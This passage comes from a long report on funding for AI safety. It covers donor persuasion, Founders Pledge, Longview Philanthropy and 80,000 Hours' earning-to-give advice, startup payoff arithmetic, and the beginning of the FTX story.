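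Buterin says the institute has shifted from research to cultural and political advocacy, and he worries that well-funded lobbying could lead to bans on open-source AI or entrench a single company. He has turned to defensive technology, recently putting about $40 million into areas such as secure hardware, cybersecurity and early detection of pandemics. Only some of that would count as AI safety. His 2021 gift to the institute came with no conditions, so the institute could keep that money even if he stopped supporting it. Coefficient's grantees lack this protection because they depend on new funding decisions every year or two.

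### Did the argument also create AI companies?

Someone who becomes convinced that AI could end the world may decide to fund safety research, but may also decide to build AI before somebody worse does.

In December 2015, eleven months after his gift, Musk co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and several others. He has often said that he did it because he feared leaving advanced AI to Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind and, in his view, worried too little about safety. In a May 2015 email that fits this account, Altman told him that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Both men have since had reasons to tell the story in their own favour, but the email predates their quarrel. Concern about AI risk very likely contributed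 to Musk's decision, though rivalry with Google also played a part, and it is hard to know how much of the concern came from CSER, Bostrom or the institute.

According to Alton, in *The end is nigh*, Altman has credited Yudkowsky with being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman isn't the most reliable source for this, because the remark embarrasses one of his company's best-known critics. Alton also notes that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board, and he later led the first investment round in Anthropic. The people who spread the argument about AI risk were therefore close to the beginnings of three leading AI companies.

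The argument may even help such companies hire. Tallinn told Hsu that a lab leader who acknowledges the danger has more legitimacy with talented staff, who can see for themselves that AI might get out of hand. As evidence, he cited the billions Mark Zuckerberg paid to recruit researchers, which he took as a sign that dismissing the risk is expensive. This is weak support, because Meta had other reasons to pay so much, including that it was behind.

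The usual reply is that AI companies would have arisen anyway. Hsu put a strong version of this to Tallinn, taken from the philosopher Nick Land, in which capital pays for new technology, the technology earns more capital, and the process doesn't depend on Altman, Musk or anyone else. Some evidence for this predates OpenAI. When the Future of Life Institute announced its grants in July 2015, it was already describing "rapid industry investment" in smarter AI (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

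This answer is convincing for the industry as a whole, because Google had the money, the computers and DeepMind, and could see for itself that AI would be profitable. It is less convincing for OpenAI in particular, and the number of companies could matter even if the technology was coming regardless. According to Tallinn, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis once planned to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to make AI safe. The plan failed once OpenAI existed, followed by Anthropic, Musk's xAI and others, because a company that slows down when its rivals are so close can no longer compete.

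If Tallinn is right, founding OpenAI did harm even if AI was inevitable. But he is a former DeepMind investor who has known Hassabis since about 2011, and he may judge DeepMind's plan too generously. The plan required Google to let DeepMind stop working on a very valuable product, and every other company and country to stay behind for years. Without OpenAI, a rival with no interest in safety might have ended DeepMind's lead a little later. Some of the wealth that OpenAI created is also now due to be distributed as grants through the OpenAI Foundation.

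Part of the objection also applies to donors who have no involvement with AI companies. Tallinn says that much of the safety community's technical research has ended up helping AI capabilities, an admission that isn't in his interest because he funds this research. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. Tallinn also says that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that a project can have a large effect without anyone being sure whether the effect is good.

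In April 2026 Tallinn estimated that the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and training, and less than $1 billion on AI safety. Manifund later forecast nearly $2 billion in safety funding for 2026, which is still a tiny fraction of AI spending. If spreading the argument about AI risk increased AI spending by a tenth of a percent, that would add another $1 billion a year, about twenty times what Tallinn gave in 2024. Even a small percentage increase in AI spending could therefore outweigh a large gift to safety, although these figures don't measure the harm, because a dollar spent building AI doesn't cancel out a dollar spent making it safe.

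The formula for comparing fundraising efforts leaves this out. A fair score for persuasion would subtract the expected harm, which depends on who is being persuaded. The deduction is probably close to zero for someone like Tuna, who had no plans to start a technology company, but it could easily be larger than the $10 million for Musk, who regularly starts companies.

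## Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy: persuasion as a professional service

Tuna and Tallinn both made the first approach themselves, so it is hard to tell from their cases how often persuasion works when someone has to find the donors. Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy employ people full time to find and persuade donors. Their published totals also include people who have promised money but not yet paid any.

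### Signing founders before they sell

Founders Pledge grew out of Founders Forum, a network of European technology entrepreneurs, in 2015. It recruits founders who already have a company rather than training people to start one. A founder joins by promising to give away a share of what she personally makes when she sells. Joining is free, and Founders Pledge takes no cut of the money. Over the next few years, she can go to its events, meet other members and read its research on charities. When she sells, she gives the promised share directly to charities or pays it into a charitable account. An adviser helps her decide where it should go and can recommend charities that the research team has vetted, but she makes the final choice.

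People find it easier to promise a share of money they don't have yet, and Henry Stanley, a member who co-founded the company Mast, says that being around founders who pledge a large part of their proceeds "shifts your reference point for what's normal". Starting early also helps the adviser. Laura McGarry of the fundraising consultancy Graham-Pelton warns in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that charities risk looking transactional if they court the newly rich only after the payday. The drawback is that Founders Pledge signs up many people whose companies will never make them rich.

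The table shows its totals for all causes.

| Date | Members | Pledged | Paid | Paid share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,776 | $9.3B | $891M | 9.6% |
| April 2025 | over 2,050 | over $11.5B | over $1.5B | 13% |
| November 2026 | over 2,300 | over $13.6B | $1.9B | 14% |

The 2025 row comes from Founders Pledge's account of its history, and the 2026 row from its *Support our mission*. A post from late 2025 put members' total donations at over $2 billion. This is probably a mistake or a different way of counting, because Founders Pledge's *Funding high-impact global change* (2026) gives a total of $1.7 billion as of March 2026.

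"Paid" here means that the money has left the founder, though a charity may not have it yet. By the end of 2022, members had donated $839 million, but only $284 million had gone on to working charities and funds, according to Founders Pledge. Most of the difference was presumably sitting in foundations and donor-advised funds. Similarly, the first people to sign the Giving Pledge have donated an estimated $206 billion, roughly 80% of it to private foundations (Fortune, 2025). Founders Pledge's money now moves faster. In 2025 its members contributed $359 million, and $297 million went out in grants.

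The 14% paid share is a poor measure of whether founders keep their promises. The 241 people who joined in 2025 immediately added $1.5 billion to the pledged total, but few of them can have sold a company since. Comparing the money paid by November 2026 with the pledges made by May 2023 allows for some of this delay and raises the share to about 20%, although some of that money came from people who joined later. The eventual share is probably higher still, because a start-up can easily take ten years to sell. But it is unlikely to get anywhere near 100%, because many start-ups fail, and a founder who pledged a tenth of her proceeds and made nothing owes nothing. A better test would be to look only at members who have sold their companies and see how much of their pledges they have paid.

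The paid total also overstates what Founders Pledge has caused. Founders who sign a charitable pledge are more likely than others to be generous already, and some would have given the same amount without it. The total includes gifts to any charity. In 2025, about $193 million of the $359 million, or 54%, went to charities and funds that Founders Pledge recommends. From its founding to March 2026, the recommended charities received $493 million, some of it from the general public.

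### How little of it goes to AI

Founders Pledge doesn't publish a total for AI safety, but the share seems very small. At the rate of its grants in the first half of 2026, its catastrophic-risk fund would give about $2 million a year to frontier AI, or 1% of what the recommended charities received in 2025. Members can also give to AI safety groups directly, so the true share is higher by an unknown amount.

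Most of the large grants Founders Pledge reports are for health and climate. Its largest grant to a recommended group was $23 million in December 2025 to DEPLOY/US, which works on climate policy. Its climate fund alone invested about $40 million that year, according to the *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025). Even its catastrophic-risk money is spread across several risks. For example, a $400,000 grant in May 2025 paid for research on how to end a nuclear war once it has started.

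Founders Pledge never set out to raise money for AI safety in particular, so none of this is a failure by its own standards. But the $13.6 billion in pledges is a poor guide to how much AI safety groups can expect. If all of it arrived and 1% went to AI, they would get $136 million, about a third of what Coefficient Giving gave them in 2025.

The funders of Founders Pledge are more interested in AI than its grants would indicate. Open Philanthropy awarded it $4 million in April 2025, and Tallinn is among the donors who have made six-figure, multi-year commitments towards its running costs. Members covered over 30% of those costs in 2024. Some of the money it uses to persuade new donors therefore comes from people whom others had already convinced.

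### Longview: one donor at a time

Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018. Its main clients are people who give more than $1 million a year and might give much more. Longview offers them lessons on AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, introductions to experts and other donors, and a list of grants that fit their interests. It then checks the recipients, helps with the paperwork and reports on what the money achieved. Longview covers far fewer causes than Founders Pledge, so a donor who stays with it is much more likely to fund AI safety.

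Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes how Longview chooses which grants to recommend. Staff first draw up a long list of promising projects from their own research and a network of experts. They investigate the best ones in two stages, beginning with questions such as what would happen without the grant and why it might fail. At least two staff members must consider a project exceptional before Longview recommends it. The donor then receives a written report with numerical predictions and the best case against the grant. After the grant is paid, staff check in with the recipient and consider whether they would make the same grant again.

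This takes a lot of work for each donor, and Longview has gradually moved away from small ones. In 2022 it opened the Emerging Challenges Fund, which anyone could pay into. The fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, about $690 each. The private Frontier AI Fund raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid out $11.1 million of it to 18 organisations (Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*). Longview is now closing the public fund because running one takes sustained attention and Longview thinks it is better at advising major donors (Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*).

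Longview's totals, which again cover all its causes, have grown quickly.

| Period | Money directed | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2024 | about $100M | no figure |
| 2025 | over $70M | about 24 by the end of the year |
| 2026 | about $200M (target) | 35 by November |

The money figures come from Longview Philanthropy's *Business Operations Analyst/Associate*, a job advertisement from spring 2026. Longview's figure for money directed in 2025 rose from over $50 million to over $60 million and then over $70 million, probably as late gifts came in. Even $60 million was more than double the 2024 amount. "Directed" covers both grants that donors made on Longview's advice and money that passed through its funds.

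The running total of AI grants on Longview's website was $89 million at the end of 2025, about half of all the money Longview had directed by then. By June 2026 the total was $266 million. If both numbers count the same kind of money, Longview moved $177 million to AI in six months and nearly reached its 2026 target for all causes. One or two very large gifts could explain the increase, as could a change in what the website counts.

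Part of the growth came from donors who already accepted the case for AI risk. Longview increasingly works with such donors, who want help to give more, faster or to better projects. It expects many new major donors to be people who work in the AI industry or own shares in it, including Anthropic's staff, according to its *Account Manager, Advising*. In 2025 Longview also began advising people who want to give over $100,000 a year to AI safety, but only if they already understand the case for it. It has held dinners and group sessions for them, including one for finance professionals and one for a technology company's employees.

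Advising a donor who is already convinced can still be valuable. Some projects need money from a particular country or industry, and others want a second funder so that they don't depend solely on Coefficient. Longview argues that a dollar that fills such a gap can do several times as much good as another dollar from an existing funder. But that claim is about where the money goes. A rise from $70 million to $200 million in the money Longview directs doesn't mean that it has persuaded nearly three times as many people to care about AI.

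### What a dollar of persuasion brings in

Founders Pledge reports that its members donated $31.10 in 2025 for every dollar it spent, including $16.90 to its recommendations. Those ratios imply running costs of about $11.5 million. They also appear to credit Founders Pledge with every dollar its members gave, whereas a proper giving multiplier counts only the money moved because of the organization's spending.

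Giving What We Can, the group behind the 10% pledge, has published three evaluations that try to estimate this. It uses its donation records, which cover about 20,000 donors and pledgers and more than $80 million a year, to project that the average new pledger will donate roughly $100,000 over a lifetime, after allowing for people who stop. It then surveys pledgers about what they would have given without the pledge, and counts only donations to charities it considers highly effective. These adjustments reduce the $100,000 to about $15,000.

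For 2025, Giving What We Can estimates that it produced $16 million in value for these charities at a cost of $2.3 million:

$$\text{giving multiplier} = \frac{\$16\text{ million}}{\$2.3\text{ million}} \approx 7$$

The survey is the weakest part of the calculation. Pledgers have to guess what they would have given if they had never come across the organisation. They may give it too much credit because they like it, or too little because they prefer to think they would have been generous anyway. There is no obvious way to check their answers.

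The first evaluation, for 2020 to 2022, found a multiplier of about 30, and the next found 6. This is partly because the estimated value of a pledge fell from about $22,000 to $15,000, but the organisation's growth is probably a bigger reason. The first evaluation credited it with about $62 million in value over three years, which at a multiplier of 30 implies costs of roughly $700,000 a year. By 2025 its yearly costs had more than tripled, while the value it produced each year had fallen by about a fifth. The latest evaluation also found that pledgers drop out faster than Giving What We Can had assumed, although those who stay give more over time.

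That history should worry anyone who wants to expand a fundraising group. A multiplier is an average over money already spent, as Giving What We Can warns, and the next dollar spent may bring in much less. The most willing donors tend to sign up first, so a larger team has to approach people who are harder to convince.

Giving What We Can's figures give some idea of how far to mark down Founders Pledge's. Giving What We Can recorded $80 million in donations, or about $35 per dollar of its costs, close to the $31.10 that Founders Pledge reports. After adjustments, it claims $7, a fifth of that. The same markdown would leave Founders Pledge with about $6. The comparison is rough, because Giving What We Can's $7 includes future gifts from new pledgers, and entrepreneurs may respond differently from people on ordinary salaries. Still, $6 is a respectable return for a charity that mostly raises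 money for health and climate. The return for AI safety alone is far lower, at 17 cents per dollar (about $2 million a year in AI grants against $11.5 million in costs), before deducting grants that would have been made anyway.

Longview hasn't published a comparable multiplier, and its costs are less clear. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended a $15.2 million grant for Longview's operations, later raised to almost $16 million. Longview's job advertisements offer salaries from $88,000 for a junior operations role to more than $264,000 for a senior grantmaker. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including offices, travel and events, a staff of 25 would cost about $6 million a year, and the grant would last around two and a half years.

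On that guess, Longview directed about $11 for every dollar it spent in 2025. Reaching $200 million in 2026 with 35 staff would raise this to about $23. Counting only a fifth of the money, as with Founders Pledge, would reduce these figures to about $2.20 and $4.60. But a fifth could be far too high for an AI engineer who had already decided to fund safety research, and too low for a retired investor who had never heard of it, so the true return depends mostly on how much of the money comes from each kind of donor.

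### The fortunes that nobody is courting

Both organisations find many of their donors in and around technology. Some writers in effective altruism think the movement has neglected potential donors in other fields, mainly because its members live in the same few cities as young tech billionaires. By one count there are about 3,300 billionaires, including 1,000 in the United States and 400 in China. Many are over 50, made their money in older industries such as oil or retail, and avoid publicity. Those who are optimistic about persuading them argue that these billionaires got rich by being practical and open-minded, often want to give something back, and are frustrated by the failures of ordinary charities.

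Some very rich people have hardly thought about giving their money away. One writer was shocked by an interview with Philippe Laffont, who founded the investment firm Coatue and backs AI companies. By the writer's account, Laffont had been too busy to think about philanthropy but wanted to do something someday. It shouldn't be hard to get dinner with someone like him, and even a small increase in the chance that he gives well might justify a serious effort.

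The usual reply is that getting dinner with a billionaire is easier than persuading one to give. Billionaires lead very different lives from most effective altruists and mostly don't care about the movement's ideas. A fundraiser might spend five to thirty years courting them and raise nothing. The work is thankless, and few talented people want to do it. One writer who gave this reply still thought much more of this work should be done, and guessed there was room for another 20 to 60 people.

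Many older donors also feel that giving should be local. Bob Lurie, who made his money in property and once owned the San Francisco Giants, signed the Giving Pledge in 2025 with his wife Connie. They have funded early-career scientists, and in 2024 they made seven-figure gifts to Californian institutions such as San Jose State University and the Monterey Bay Aquarium, according to Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025). An adviser would have to persuade them to prioritise a danger that many people still find far-fetched over a university they know. This isn't hopeless, since a fundraiser who gives talks at companies reports that a surprising number of people in their forties and fifties start donating afterwards, and animal welfare groups have had some success with old money. But neither example involves a cause as speculative as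 AI risk.

Large foundations built on older fortunes already spend money on AI, though mostly on problems other than catastrophic risk. The MacArthur Foundation belongs to a coalition called Humanity AI, which plans to put more than $500 million over five years into areas such as democracy, education, work and security. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists journalism and workers' rights among the subjects of the first grants. These funders already think AI matters, but an adviser would still need to convince them that it could cause a catastrophe. They also have their own staff and strategies, so they might be harder to persuade than a billionaire with no plan for giving.

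Nuclear weapons may be a better subject to start with. Older donors grew up with the threat of nuclear war and don't need a new theory to take it seriously. Longview advises what it calls traditional philanthropists, who give seven or eight figures a year and may support nuclear policy, AI safety or both. Its nuclear team has held a summit for Giving Pledge signers and other philanthropists. A donor who comes for advice on nuclear policy gets to know advisers who also work on AI, although she doesn't have to fund AI safety.

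Advisers wouldn't need to succeed often. Suppose an adviser costs $250,000 a year and works for ten years before anyone gives, for a total of $2.5 million. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar that arrives after ten years is worth about 39 cents, so she would have to raise roughly $45 million in new money for AI safety to match Giving What We Can's multiplier of 7. One donor per decade who gave 5% of a $1 billion fortune would be enough. But a gift that takes ten years would come too late for anyone who expects the most dangerous AI systems to arrive sooner.

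## 80,000 Hours and earning to give: advising people to take high salaries or start companies

Founders Pledge and Longview look for people who are already rich or soon might be, whereas the careers organisation 80,000 Hours started with people who had no money yet. From 2011 the organisation, named after the number of hours in a typical career, suggested that idealistic graduates could take a well-paid job and donate much of the salary. It has revised that advice several times since, mostly in response to how much money other donors seemed to have.

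### The retreat from earning to give

80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* illustrates the original argument with Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google. An engineer like him earning $250,000 could donate half and still have $125,000 to live on. A typical nonprofit chief executive earned about $65,000 at the time, so the donations could pay nearly two such salaries. The engineer could also switch causes at any time, which is much harder for someone who has spent ten years becoming an expert in one.

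Earning to give was simple, controversial and popular with journalists. 80,000 Hours (2015) admitted in July 2015 that it had pushed the idea "very heavily as a marketing strategy" and that this may have been a mistake. Its staff had also changed their minds about earning to give. The post's author asked the team what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. The four answers ranged from 10% to 20%.

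One reason was that organisations in the movement reported more trouble finding people than money. Another was that Moskovitz and Tuna planned to spend most of their fortune within 30 to 40 years, and they would need people to spend it well. Musk and Open Philanthropy were also now funding AI safety, which had been an obscure subject a couple of years earlier. Persuading existing funders had worked, and this weakened the case for creating new earners.

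In November 2015, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, called for "less earning to give and more direct work" in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. AI safety was one of his examples. Research groups in Oxford and Cambridge had won large grants but might not be able to fill the posts they funded. Open Philanthropy had added little to Musk's gift because it thought the remaining good proposals needed no more money. Todd argued that higher salaries wouldn't help much, since the skills took years to learn and few people were interested.

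Todd also wanted fewer new fundraising groups, which he saw as a higher-leverage form of earning to give. He was arguing against putting more effort into either persuading donors or creating them. He still recommended earning to give to some people, such as those with a real gift for trading or technology start-ups and those already doing well in such a career.

Others in the movement thought that 50% to 80% of its members should earn to give. They pointed to the Against Malaria Foundation, which needed only a couple of staff but could use millions of dollars. Todd answered that GiveWell had picked that charity because it was short of money, not people. Anyone who started from an AI research institute that was short of staff would reach the opposite conclusion. He was right, but this shows only that the best share of members earning to give depends on the cause.

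It is less obvious that too many people were earning to give. Only 10% of attendees at the movement's main conference in 2015 planned to do it long term, which was already at the bottom of the range the staff had suggested. Attendees may not be typical, since a trader has less reason to go than a charity worker. But organisations surveyed at the event also said they were only slightly shorter of people than of money. Some readers still concluded that 80,000 Hours considered earning to give a bad choice for almost everyone.

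Todd's forecast was also wrong. He expected that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold within a couple of years, because many of them had just started high-paying careers. He later estimated that giving from every source in the movement, including Open Philanthropy, grew only 2.6-fold between 2015 and early 2020.

### Too much money, then too little

By July 2021 Todd believed the surplus of money had grown. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) he estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes, a sum that had grown by 37% a year since 2015. The number of committed people had recently grown by only 10% to 20% a year. Donors were giving away about $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of the committed sum.

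He illustrated the gap with made-up numbers, supposing that the movement's donors want to employ 30% of its members at $100,000 each and can spend 2% of their capital a year without shrinking it.

| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $10B | $50B |
| Members | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Yearly income from capital | $200M | $1,000M |
| Cost of employing 30% of members | $75M | $225M |
| Money left over each year | $125M | $775M |

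Todd thought that someone who could run a large project or evaluate grants was usually worth more than a donor giving $3 million a year, and often more than one giving $10 million. Hardly any salary is high enough to fund donations of that size. He advised people early in their careers to "very seriously consider options besides earning to give first".

His estimate depended heavily on two fortunes. Moskovitz and Tuna accounted for $22.5 billion of the $46 billion, and the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX for another $16.5 billion. Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value. It went bankrupt in November 2022. Todd later estimated that the movement's capital had fallen to about a third of its earlier level and that an extra dollar had become about twice as valuable. Open Philanthropy judged that about 45% of its recent grants for the long-term future, a category that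 includes AI safety, would no longer meet its standard.

Todd agreed that a shortage of money made earning to give more attractive for people on ordinary professional salaries. But 80,000 Hours (2023) became more sceptical of "highly ambitious earning to give", which means trying to become extremely rich. It worried that someone who makes billions for charity may be tempted to break rules to protect the fortune, and that nobody may have the power to stop them. It also removed founding new projects from its list of top career paths, partly because there was less money to fund them.

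The shortage may have been milder in AI safety than elsewhere. Ben West, who sold a start-up and had intended to donate the proceeds, guessed after FTX's collapse that new donors had nearly replaced its money in AI safety. He estimated that earning to give for AI safety was worth between half and twice as much as it had been, compared with two to ten times as much for work that builds the effective altruism movement.

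In 2026, 80,000 Hours is still lukewarm about earning to give. It doesn't consider it "typically the best way to make an impact", but suggests it to people who suit a high-paying job and have no equally good way to help directly. It is unsure how much to recommend trying to get very rich, though it accepts that one person who succeeded might do more good than everyone else who is earning to give combined. Parts of its advice page seem to date from early 2023, so they may not fully reflect how much AI safety funding has grown since.

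80,000 Hours' *Founding new organisations* is also cautious about companies built purely for growth. A founder learns a lot from running one but is often committed for five to ten years, so it is a slow way to prepare for running a charity. For people who want to donate the profits, the article recommends a training programme called Founding to Give.

Kaufman has also moved away from earning to give. He left Google in 2022 to help build a system for detecting new pandemics in wastewater. He and his wife, Julia Wise, still donate, though much less than before, and they expect to do most of their good through their jobs.

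### What salaried donors gave

Kaufman and Wise had given about $2 million over 13 years by the end of 2022, or roughly $154,000 a year. About half went to GiveWell's global health charities. It would take about 2,300 couples giving that much each year, all of it to AI safety, to match what Coefficient Giving committed to the field in 2025.

Most members of the movement give far less. One forum writer, using data from 2019, put the median at about 3% of income, or $2,100 a year for someone earning $70,000. The main source on the movement's members is the EA Survey, an online questionnaire that anyone involved can fill in. From the 2019 survey, the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that the movement had about 6,500 active members (plausibly 4,700 to 10,000), around 2,300 of them highly engaged.

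People who choose to answer such a survey probably care more about the movement than those who don't. They also report their own donations, and may round up. Both problems would make the typical donation look too high. But the survey covers students and charity staff as well as high earners, so 3% is a poor guide to donations by people who took a job in order to give. It can also easily miss a handful of very large donors, who matter more to the total than everybody else.

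According to Todd's estimate of giving in early 2020, about 60% of the $420 million came through Open Philanthropy, 20% from GiveWell's other donors and 20% from everyone else.

| Source, all causes | Estimated yearly giving |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $252M |
| GiveWell's other donors | $84M |
| Everyone else | $84M |

"Everyone else" included rich donors such as Tallinn, but even if every dollar in the last two rows had come from people on salaries, they would have given only two-thirds as much as one couple's grantmaker. Divided among 6,500 active members, that $84 million comes to about $12,900 each. The average member would have had to earn about $430,000 a year to give that much at 3% of income, so a small minority must have given most of the money.

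Staff at 80,000 Hours had worried that people would take high-paying jobs and then keep the money, but over ten years they saw many stick to their plans to donate. These were people the organisation knew, who had often made public pledges or had friends who also donated. Todd was more pessimistic about pledgers in general, and in his 2021 estimate he assumed that 80% of the money promised to Giving What We Can would never arrive.

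Salaried donors may be more useful than their share of the total implies, because they can pay for small projects that a large grantmaker has no time to investigate. They also make charities less dependent on one funder, but West thought this alone made a dollar from someone else worth only 1% to 20% more to a charity that relied mostly on Open Philanthropy.

*What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding* mentions that One for the World, which asks people for a modest pledge, has come across potential billionaire donors by introducing so many people to effective giving. If that happens even occasionally, recruiting people on ordinary salaries is partly a way to find donors who are already rich.

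### Shulman's startup arithmetic

If a few large donations make up most of the total, someone who wants to donate as much as possible might do better by trying to make a fortune than by saving from a salary. Carl Shulman, who was director of careers research at 80,000 Hours in early 2012, argued this using data on founders' earnings.

Shulman (2012), in *Salary or startup?*, used a study by the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward, who followed thousands of American start-ups after venture capitalists invested in them. They calculated what the whole founding team's shares were worth, in 2006 dollars, when the company went public, was sold or failed.

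| Founding team's payoff | Share of companies | Share of all founders' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1M | 67.4% | 0.7% |
| $1M to $10M | 19.7% | 7.7% |
| $10M to $100M | 11.0% | 40.7% |
| Over $100M | 1.9% | 50.9% |

The average team made $9.2 million, but the median team made less than $1 million. The bottom two-thirds averaged only about $96,000, so a large share of these teams must have made almost nothing. About half of the money went to fewer than 2% of companies.

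The median time from investment to exit was 49 months, so the average team earned about $2.25 million per year of work. A later paper by the same economists estimated that the average founder earned $5.8 million including salary, or around $1.4 million a year.

For someone who only wants to live well, this is a worse deal than it looks. The first million dollars can buy a house, while the tenth hardly changes anything. Economists often describe this with a formula in which the value of one more dollar to a person who has $x$ dollars is

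$$u'(x) = x^{-\gamma}$$

Here γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to that person as they get richer. If γ is 2, someone with twice as much money gets a quarter as much benefit from the next dollar. Hall and Woodward used this kind of formula to calculate the guaranteed payment that would be as good as a founding team's gamble. That payment is the full $9.2 million if γ is 0, where every dollar counts the same, but $2 million if γ is 1, $900,000 if it is 2 and $600,000 if it is 3.

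Shulman argued that a donor should treat γ as close to 0. A tenth pair of shoes does little for a donor, but her tenth donation can vaccinate a tenth child, who benefits as much as the first. A 10% chance of donating $10,000 is therefore about as good as donating $1,000 for certain. The gamble that was worth $900,000 to a cautious founder is worth ten times as much to a donor.

Shulman suggested that a founder could keep the first $10 million and donate half of anything above it. If a whole team did so, the table implies an average donation of about $3.6 million, compared with $4.6 million if the team gave away half of everything. Nearly all the money comes from the biggest successes, so founders can keep the proceeds of smaller ones without reducing donations much.

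### When the gamble stops paying

The argument fails if the donation is large compared with the cause, as Shulman acknowledged. A founder with $50 million in 2015 could have paid for the Future of Life Institute's whole first round of AI safety grants and had most of her money left. A 10% chance of giving $50 million would therefore have been worth much less than a certain $5 million. But $50 million would be less than 3% of the funding Manifund expects for 2026, so AI safety donors can now take much bigger risks than they could in 2015, though a small specialty within the field can still quickly reach the point where it has little use for more money.

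The value of a founder's donation also depends on how rich other donors are at the time. One estimate puts the correlation between the start-up market and the stock market at 0.7, where 1 means they move in perfect step. A founder is therefore most likely to sell her company for a lot of money when Moskovitz's shares are also doing well and charities need her money least. Suppose that good times and lean times are equally common, and that a dollar does twice as much good in lean times, as Todd thought it did after FTX failed. A donor who gives the same amount every year then does an average of 1.5 units of good per dollar. A founder who can only sell in good times does 1 unit per dollar, so she has to give 50% more to do as much good.

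In 2021 Todd advised the movement's investors to avoid assets its largest donors already owned, which then meant Facebook, FTX, Ethereum and, more generally, big American technology companies. A career is harder to diversify than savings, but the same advice would favour starting a medical device company, for example, over a cryptocurrency company.

Another drawback is that a lucky founder may have to decide where to give tens of millions of dollars on her own. If 100 salaried donors gave the same amount between them, 100 people would have thought about where it should go. She can reduce this problem by promising in advance to let a fund or a group of other donors make some of the decisions.

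### A salaried donor and a founder who usually fails

Shulman's figures leave out everyone who never gets venture capital. An invented example shows how much this matters. Two engineers each earn $120,000 a year, the Google salary in his article. The first stays in her job and donates half her salary, $60,000 a year, for five years. The second, who would have donated the same share, quits to start a company with a friend. She has a 10% chance of finding investors within a year, and if she does, she sells or closes the company four years later. Her half of the average team's payoff is $4.6 million, and she donates half of that. The example uses a discount rate of 10% a year and ignores tax.

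| | Stays in her job | Founds and never gives up | Founds, but goes back after a year without investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations from salary | $230,000 | $0 | $160,000 |
| Expected donations from the company | $0 | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Total in today's money | $230,000 | $140,000 | $300,000 |

The founder who refuses to give up donates much less on average than the employee. She would need about a 16% chance of finding investors to match the employee's donations. If she is willing to return to her old job after a bad first year, she comes out ahead on average, because failure costs her only one year of donations. But even then, there is only about a 3% chance that her company will pay its founders $1 million or more, and in most cases she will have given less than the employee.

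### Ben West's account

West's advice fits this example. He thought it was reasonable to spend about six months starting a company, then shut it down if no top incubator accepted it. Incubators give young companies money and advice in return for shares. The best-known, Y Combinator, accepts about 2% of applicants.

West updated the startup estimate using Y Combinator's companies. He divided the combined value of the most valuable ones, about $560 billion, by the number of companies the incubator had backed, 3,951 including the failures. He assumed that companies had an average of 2.3 founders, who together owned 35% of the company, which comes to almost $22 million per founder. After adjusting for each company's age, he estimated $3.8 million per founder per year, or $1.3 million with a discount rate of 20% a year.

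These figures are probably too optimistic for anyone deciding whether to quit a job. Five companies made up a quarter of the value, many valuations dated from the 2021 boom, and founders often can't sell their shares at the stated price. West valued every company missing from his list at zero, which lowers the estimate, but he thought correcting this would add only about 5%. The bigger problem is that the calculation leaves out the 98% of applicants Y Combinator rejects.

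West replied that rejection doesn't mean earning nothing. Y Combinator turned him down, and he still made roughly as much as his estimate. He knew of two companies with ties to effective altruism that got in, of which one ended up worth about nothing and the other had a $500 million exit. He thought founders who fail usually keep something of value, because employers are impressed by a company that grew to 30 staff even if it never made its founders rich. He was mostly speculating, since he knew few people who had spent years on a plausible company and failed.

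West can't disclose what his company sold for. He put the money he meant to donate into a donor-advised fund straight after the sale, for tax reasons. When he described this, about 20% of it had reached charities. He mainly looked for causes where he disagreed with Open Philanthropy, which led him towards animal welfare and preventing the worst possible futures. Later he took a job at an effective altruist charity and accepted a lower salary instead of donating to it.

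## FTX: a fortune made in order to give, and its collapse

Sam Bankman-Fried followed the same plan as Ben West, but he made far more money and then lost it through fraud. He went into finance to earn money to donate, founded FTX, and for about a year looked likely to become one of the largest funders of AI safety. A New York jury convicted him of fraud a year after FTX went bankrupt.

### From a lunch to an exchange

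In 2012 Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted to work on animal welfare. He had lunch with William MacAskill, one of the philosophers who founded effective altruism, who was visiting to look for people willing to earn to give. MacAskill presented earning to give "as if it were a business plan", according to *Sequoia Capital on how William MacAskill and Sam Bankman-Fried met* (2022). If saving a life costs $2,000, a million dollars saves 500 people and a billion dollars saves 500,000. Bankman-Fried decided to pursue a high salary so that he could donate it.

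| Date | Step | Years since the lunch |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Meets MacAskill | 0 |
| 2014 | Joins Jane Street, a trading firm | 2 |
| Late 2017 | Founds Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm | 5 |
| 2019 | Launches FTX, where customers deposit and trade cryptocurrency | 7 |
| February 2022 | Opens the Future Fund to make large grants | about 10 |
| November 2022 | FTX goes bankrupt and the fund closes | about 10 |

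The large grants came about ten years after the career choice, and the fund that made them lasted less than nine months.

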